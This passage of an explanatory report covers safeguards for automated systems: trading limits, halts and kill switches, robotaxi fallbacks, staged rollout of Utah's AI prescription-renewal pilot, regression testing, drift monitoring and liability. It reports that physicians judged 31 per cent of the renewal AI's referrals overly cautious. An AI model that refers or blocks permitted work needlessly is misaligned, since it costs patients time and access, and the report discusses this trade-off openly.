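Financial regulators require several kinds of limit for this reason. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, American brokers with direct access to an exchange must have automated controls that block certain orders before they reach it. These include orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they are duplicates. European rules in force since 2018 require limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number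 of messages a firm sends. They also require a trading system to switch itself off after it has run a strategy a preset number of times, and to stay off until a member of staff turns it on again.

A warning that people can dismiss is much weaker than a block. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in 2024, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The trader dismissed a pop-up warning without having to read all of it, and the remaining $189 billion went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A limit that rejected the entire order would have prevented those sales.

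### How quickly a system can stop

When a limit fails, the damage depends on how fast it accumulates and how long it continues:

loss ≈ loss rate × time to stop.

Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. If it had stopped after one minute, it would have lost about $10 million, which a firm of its size could have survived without a rescue. This is an approximation, because a firm that stops trading still has to sell the shares it bought by mistake.

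Stopping a faulty system involves noticing the problem, deciding to act and carrying out the decision. A kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's open orders at once, shortens only the last step. According to the SEC, Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its mistaken trades collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The account grew so fast that an automatic block would have acted within seconds.

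Harm from prescriptions builds up more slowly, but people also take longer to notice it. If a system issues three harmful renewals a day and nobody notices for 60 days, it will issue 180 of them. Halving the time to notice would prevent 90, while cutting the shutdown time from an hour to a second would prevent almost none.

### When stopping does harm

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and came to a stop. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

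Pulling over is often right, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash. In this case the fallback relied on a wrong estimate of what had happened, and staying still would have been much safer. But on a freeway, a rule to stay still after every collision would leave passengers in the path of fast traffic. Engineers therefore can't choose one minimal risk condition (the state a vehicle should reach when it can't continue safely) for every road. They can require stronger evidence before the car moves again, such as confirmation that nobody is near the wheels.

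Dozens of robotaxis stopping at once can hold up a fire engine, even though a single stopped car is normally a minor nuisance. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers. Waymo said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit traffic lights that day, but those waiting for remote staff blocked streets, and the company suspended its service.

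Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would wait less before crossing dark junctions. This removes some of the delays but leaves more decisions to the cars' software. The company could also have planned for the surge in requests to remote staff by having cars park away from junctions when the queue grew too long.

### Trading halts and kill switches

A halt stops trading in one share or in the whole market for a set time. Soon after the Flash Crash, American regulators proposed pausing a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, as *US regulators call for circuit-breakers but exchange risks remain, says expert* reported. Exchanges later replaced that rule with price bands that move with the market. They also halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, again if it falls by 13 per cent,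 and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20 per cent.

The futures market began to recover after its five-second pause in 2010, which suggests that halts help, though a single case can't show what would have happened without one. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded the following year that the halts had worked as intended and had not set off a rush to sell before trading stopped. On 16 March the index kept falling after the halt and closed 12 per cent down. That isn't strong evidence against halts, because the pandemic was bad news for companies and a pause can't raise their value.

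China had a much worse experience. In January 2016 it began halting trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 per cent and closing it for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and regulators dropped the rule that day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. In its model, traders sell before a halt because they fear being unable to sell later, which makes the price more volatile and a halt more likely. In terms of the feedback model, an approaching halt raises g. China's two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly, before the market closed for the day.

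Halting some shares but not others causes different problems. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and funds were hard to value while some of the shares they owned weren't trading. A pause also delays useful price changes. Lawfare cites evidence that in the first 15 seconds after the Federal Reserve publishes its minutes, American share prices have moved more consistently in the direction that lasts since 2017 than they did before.

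The evidence supports trading halts that are short, start only after unusually large price moves and cover closely linked markets together. They help most when a software fault or a temporary lack of buyers caused the move, because a few minutes are enough for staff to check the data and for buyers to return.

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether AI trading needs similar circuit breakers or kill switches, which could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule. The Bank's doubt that people can supervise trading agents strengthens the case for automatic controls.

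Switching off one faulty model is more precise than halting everyone, but it can make a fall worse. In the market with eight firms that sell into a fall and two that buy, g is 0.54 and the total fall is 2.2 times the initial one. If a regulator switches off the model that the two buyers use, g rises to 0.72 and the total fall grows to 3.6 times the initial one. The regulator would need to know whether the model was buying or selling, and would have to decide what happens to the shares its users already hold.

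### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system goes to a safe state when something breaks, as a lift does when it stops between floors. A fail-operational system has no safe state to go to, so it keeps working, perhaps less well. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car can stop, while an aeroplane has to keep flying and might circle in a safe place. Fail-operational design usually costs more because it needs backup parts or a second system that doesn't share the first one's faults.

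The same system may need both a way to stop and a way to keep running after a fault. A robotaxi that loses a camera on a quiet street can stop, but in a tunnel it needs enough working sensors, steering and brakes to drive out. A trading program can usually cancel its orders and stop, but if a payment system stops, people cannot buy food. Breeden therefore asks whether important financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions, as Ukrainian banks arranged in 2022.

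Refusing to renew a prescription can be a dangerous fallback, because a patient who suddenly stops taking a blood thinner is at risk of a stroke. It would be safer to provide a short emergency supply of the existing drug while a doctor reviews the case, unless the patient reports signs of bleeding.

For industrial control systems, which run equipment such as dams, water treatment works and traffic signals, the fallback is often conventional automation or manual control. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries, recommends that every process using AI be able to revert to one of these. It advises operators to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, for example when the AI's performance drops too low, and to explain in their emergency plans how to bypass or replace it.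 It also advises operators to agree with suppliers on when operators can turn AI features off, and to ask whether equipment can run without a constant connection to the supplier.

CISA writes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. That is sensible for a treatment works, where conditions change over hours. But a system that has to respond in milliseconds needs an automatic fallback, because a person can't approve each of its actions in time.

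The guidance is voluntary and leaves the thresholds to each operator, which is reasonable given how much dams and traffic signals differ. Operators who follow it must also keep staff able to take over, which is harder. To counter the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. Operators also need enough trained staff. If a renewal system handles 2,000 cases a day and a doctor can properly review 120, reverting to manual work takes 17 doctors. A company with only two on call can refer difficult cases to them but can't safely switch the system off.

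## Extending autonomy in stages and repairing faults after release

A system is easiest to switch off while people still do most of the work. Engineers therefore prefer to extend autonomy in stages, removing a check only when there is evidence that the system no longer needs it. Going slowly also keeps early mistakes from reaching many people.

### From silent running to spot checks

Suppose a clinic introduces software that renews prescriptions. At first, the software reaches a decision on every request, but doctors make their own decisions without seeing the software's, and the clinic compares the two. Next, the software's decisions take effect once a doctor approves them. Later, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews each one within a day or two. Finally, doctors review only a random sample.

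| Stage | Evidence that should permit the next stage | What should send the system back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Few harmful disagreements with doctors, in every important group of patients | Nothing, since no decision has taken effect |
| Prior approval | Few harmful proposals, from reviewers who also catch deliberately inserted errors | A kind of harmful proposal that silent running did not reveal |
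| Later review | Few harmful renewals, and reviews quick enough to recall most of them | More harmful renewals than the agreed limit, or one serious injury that could recur |
| Sampling | (Final stage) | A rise in errors, a serious injury, or a major change to the software or the patients |

Silent running is the only stage in which automation bias can't inflate the agreement rate. It works less well where the system's actions change what happens next. If silent software would have changed lanes and the human driver didn't, the recording can't show how the car behind would have reacted. Similarly, running a trading program silently can't show how its trades would move prices. European rules therefore require trading firms to release an algorithm under preset limits on its orders, its positions, and the number of securities and markets it trades.

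The clinic should set its limits beforehand, since people who have spent a year building something can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. Suppose it accepts 1 harmful renewal in 1,000. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 renewals without a harmful one to show that it meets that limit. If it then handles 1,000 renewals a month at the accepted rate, it should expect one harmful renewal a month, and by chance would see four or more in a single month less than once every four years. Four in a month is therefore a sensible trigger for going back a stage. If the rate rose fivefold, the clinic would hit the trigger in about three months out of four.

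### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

In October 2025, about three months before the launch, Doctronic and Utah signed a 12-month agreement that can be extended once. The agreement has no silent stage. The drug list has 192 entries in nine classes, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma, depression and glaucoma. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Patients must see a clinician after a limited number of refills, and they or the pharmacist can ask for a physician's review.

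Under the signed text from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the pharmacy has received it, and from then on they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a 10 per cent sample in the second stage. The signed text is better evidence, and the Utah Department of Commerce's later description of that stage, in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), is consistent with it.

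The law firm Hooper Lundy reported in *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the agreement counts 250 patients in total. The difference matters for rarer and riskier drugs. Only five of the 192 entries on the drug list are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients' requests were spread evenly over the list, the first 250 patients would include six or seven taking one of these drugs, far too few to justify ending prior review for them.

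The agreement lists measures for each stage but sets no passing thresholds. The first-stage measures are the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The third stage adds customer satisfaction and speed. Some of these measures could improve while the system became more dangerous. For example, the approval rate would reach 100 per cent if the software approved every request, including unsafe ones. The state wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second stage, but gave no number. Even if the AI made no harmful errors with 250 patients, that would show only that its rate of such errors is probably below 1.2 per cent.

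Utah can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but no particular result automatically returns the system to an earlier stage, so officials would have to decide under pressure what counts as bad enough. They would also have little warning of harm in the final stage. If Doctronic handled 10,000 renewals a month and ten were harmful, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that a 5 per cent sample included none of the ten (0.95^10).

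### The pilot's results

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 per cent of the time. If the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.

The second review could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the renewals the first physician had approved. If a second physician had checked every case and independently objected to 9 per cent, both would have approved only 83 per cent. The state told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. That is encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and judged each case on the information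 the AI had gathered.

The physicians considered 31 per cent of the AI's referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. State officials, however, called overcaution welcome in a new system and said they weren't rushing to reduce it, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. The officials are right, because a needless referral takes some of a patient's time, and tuning the system to avoid it may also remove referrals that the physicians thought necessary.

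On 22 October the Utah broadcaster KUER published figures for January to September that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 requests, the AI completed fewer than 600 (at most about a quarter), and both reviewing physicians rejected 13 renewals over safety concerns. The earlier 72 per cent probably counted only patients who reached a recommendation, leaving out those who gave up or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list.

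If the physicians reviewed about 600 renewals, 13 is 2.2 per cent, close to the earlier finding that both objected to about 3 per cent. At that rate, 100,000 renewals without prior review would include more than 2,000 that two physicians would have stopped. Many of those might do no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says Doctronic used a published scale to rate the disagreements it reported in the spring, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk.

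Doctronic reports no adverse events in 600 renewals, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.5 per cent (3 / 600), or 500 adverse events in 100,000 renewals. The absence of adverse events also can't show what the AI would do alone, as long as physicians stop bad renewals before they reach the pharmacy.

According to Stanford's summary of a March 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, there were no plans for an independent evaluation. Utah has since begun one with ten volunteer clinicians. It should finish before renewals stop being reviewed in advance, because after that the evaluators would be assessing renewals of medication that patients had already taken.

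Utah is extending AI to harder tasks. In October it approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A first prescription requires a diagnosis, so Doctronic's results provide little evidence for Nolla's system. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, considers most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk, but in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) she warned of this kind of "scope creep".

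### The dispute over missing records

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first stage, but the board objected mainly to the later stages.

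Daniel Aaron, a doctor who teaches law at the University of Utah, supported suspending and redesigning the pilot. He told KUER that it might harm patients and produce poor data (*Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the medical board to press for stronger safeguards.

Much of the disagreement is about what information the software can access. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected. A clinic's record also contains blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and the doctor's notes, which may include an instruction to stop taking the drug. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" and that public documents don't show that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or physicians'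 notes.

In their memorandum of 6 May, officials replied that many human prescribers lack the full record too. A covering doctor may approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, from the pharmacy's own file. Requiring the clinic's record would also exclude patients without a clinic, and 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The officials recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and that it note the reason when a patient declines.

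The comparison is fair for a single refill but weaker for a service that could become a patient's usual source of a long-term drug. The officials acknowledged this, writing that missing information matters most in chronic illness. They also cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. The state does not yet have good evidence of the pilot's benefits.

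The officials defended the drug list by saying that it already left out the drugs for which records matter most. Yet in the same memorandum they proposed new conditions for several drugs still on it:

- **Flecainide**, which treats an irregular heartbeat: remove it from the list.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent clots: ask about bleeding before each refill, supply only 30 days at first, and require current laboratory results and regular visits to a physician.
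- **Prednisone and similar steroids:** never renew a short course automatically, and require a visit after 60 days of long-term use and every three months after that.
- **Chlorthalidone**, for high blood pressure: require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at 90 days.

These proposals are sensible, but making them means accepting part of the critics' case. The reviewers' objections also support that case, since the further information they wanted included laboratory results. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, is also on the list even though doctors use blood tests to adjust its dose. Separate conditions for each drug are still better than one rule for all, because a patient renewing a prescription for allergy tablets gains little from a full record. The state later told the board that it had removed one drug, which it did not name, and tightened the requirements for records.

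Better data could settle much of the disagreement. If doctors obtained the full clinic records for 200 patients whose renewals they had approved and changed their minds about four, they could estimate that missing information affects about 2 per cent of approvals, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 5 per cent.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Staged release assumes that developers can repair the faults they find. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped but drove on too early, or did not stop at all. The company finished installing a software fix in November 2025 and filed a recall the following month.

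Most of the violations on record are dated after the fix, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, a procedure for examining whether a recall was adequate. In one case in Austin in January, a car stopped for a bus and sent remote staff a request to confirm whether the bus's signals were active, according to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board. A worker wrongly answered no and the car drove past, an error that better software for recognising buses would not prevent alone.

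The fix should be judged by the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. As with the closed lanes, a count of incidents can't show whether the rate fell, because Waymo's fleet has grown and schools that know about the problem look harder for it. But the later violations prove that the fix was incomplete, although Waymo had treated the fault as repaired.

A short period without violations is also weak evidence that a fix worked. If a fleet illegally passes an average of 1.5 school buses a week and the company installs a fix that does nothing, there is still a 22 per cent chance that the next week will pass without a violation. Two ordinary school weeks without one would be fair evidence of some improvement, but it would take 20 such weeks to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90 per cent. School holidays don't count, which matters for a fix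 installed shortly before Thanksgiving and Christmas.

Until it has that evidence, a company can limit the harm by restricting where or when its system runs. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined. By agreeing, Waymo would have lost a few hours of business a day in one city, and the request was reasonable given what happened next.

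### Why a repair needs its own tests

After changing a program, engineers rerun the tests it used to pass to check that the change hasn't broken anything. This is called regression testing. For example, a self-driving car that has been changed to wait longer behind school buses might also wait behind a parked one with its lights off and block the road. The tests therefore need to include buses the car should pass as well as buses it should stop for.

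Regression testing is especially important for learned models, because retraining can change their answers to cases unrelated to the fault. For example, a new version could raise accuracy from 95 to 96 per cent by correcting 3 per cent of all cases and spoiling another 2 per cent. About 1 in 48 of the cases that the old version handled correctly would then go wrong, and users who had learned to trust the model on those cases would get no warning.

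Developers also need test cases they didn't use to make the repair. If they adjust a car's software until it handles 20 recorded incidents, it may have learned little beyond those 20. Holding back five of them gives a fairer test, though five successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. Developers can add many more test cases by simulating variations, such as the bus on a hill or partly behind a truck.

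Engineers also need to test returning to the old version. Knight Capital's staff made the firm's losses worse by removing new code from servers where it was working.

### Monitoring for drift and reporting incidents

Distribution shift can also happen gradually after release, which engineers call drift. A change in the inputs, such as patients' ages or the drugs they request, can be seen immediately but may be harmless. A rise in errors is more direct evidence of a problem but takes longer to detect.

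Small samples often miss drift. Suppose doctors normally disagree with 2 per cent of renewals, and an alarm sounds when disagreements in a month's sample are more than three standard deviations above the average, which chance would rarely explain. If the true rate doubles to 4 per cent, a sample of 1,000 will trigger the alarm about 85 per cent of the time, but a sample of 100 will trigger it only about 11 per cent of the time. A small operator should therefore review a much larger share of its cases than a large one, but Utah's 5 to 10 per cent applies whatever the number of renewals.

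Incident reports can reveal faults that samples miss. Doctronic must tell the state about complaints and about any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but the agreement sets no deadline for individual cases. The awareness condition is also a large gap, because a patient who bleeds after an unsuitable renewal will probably go to a hospital, where nobody may connect the bleeding with an AI system. If Doctronic learned of only one adverse event in ten, its clean record over 600 renewals would be compatible with a true rate of 5 per cent.

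NHTSA requires companies to report the more serious crashes of driverless cars within five days. Passing a school bus isn't a crash, so that rule would not have revealed Waymo's fault, which was discovered largely because buses carry cameras. American aviation has a better system for near misses. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An operator could give pharmacists a similar way to report renewals they stopped in time.

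### Regulating changes in advance

Regulators used to approve a medical device in one fixed version, which suits a hip implant better than a model that its developer retrains every year. Since a 2022 change in the law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company describes in the plan the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

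For example, a plan for a sepsis alarm might allow yearly retraining on a hospital's own patients if sensitivity stays above 80 per cent on a fixed set of cases and doesn't fall by more than 2 points for any age group. If a new version failed, the hospital would keep the old one. Such a plan speeds up repairs and requires the company to choose its pass marks before it has the results. Changes that nobody foresaw still need a separate review.

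It is unclear whether any of this will apply to Doctronic. Its executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Aaron thinks the system meets the federal definition of a medical device, but the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah agreement mentions regular updates but doesn't require Doctronic to repeat a review stage after an update. If the company tunes the system to approve more renewals, the kinds of case affected should go back to prior approval, because the existing results come from a more cautious version.

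The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, monitor their systems after release, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. The listed uses don't include trading programs, and the EU is leaving cars mostly to its vehicle rules.

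### Who answers for an error

When a doctor renews the wrong drug, the patient can complain to a licensing board or sue, and the doctor's insurer usually pays if the patient wins. With Doctronic, responsibility could lie with the company, the physician named on the prescription, the pharmacy or the state. The agreement protects a named physician from professional discipline for relying on the AI if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. It also requires Doctronic to cover claims against the state offices involved. Patients can still sue the company.

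The company's terms of service could make that right hard to use. The May memorandum quotes a statement that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and describes a damages cap of $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. The officials proposed deleting the statement and lifting the cap for renewals. In August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. The state has since listed clearer terms on liability among its changes to the pilot but has not said what they are.

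A cap also weakens the company's reason to prevent errors. A renewal costs the patient $4. If 1 in 10,000 renewals caused $500,000 in harm, the expected harm would be $50 per renewal, more than twelve times the price. With a $200 cap, the company's expected cost would be 2 cents per renewal. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but an insurer pays only what its customer owes. Mello told Marketplace that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because nobody has brought the question to court.

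Responsibility is clearer in trading, where a firm answers for its programs' orders whatever caused them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty on top of its losses. The law on driverless cars is moving towards the same rule. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the company a formal notice when its car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to fine. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, not yet fully in force, makes the company behind a self-driving system responsible for how that system drives.

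From 9 December 2026, new European rules treat software as a product, so people it injures can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Claimants still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either one if the technology makes it too difficult to prove. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce, so it has to pay for the damage if it releases a poorly tested repair.
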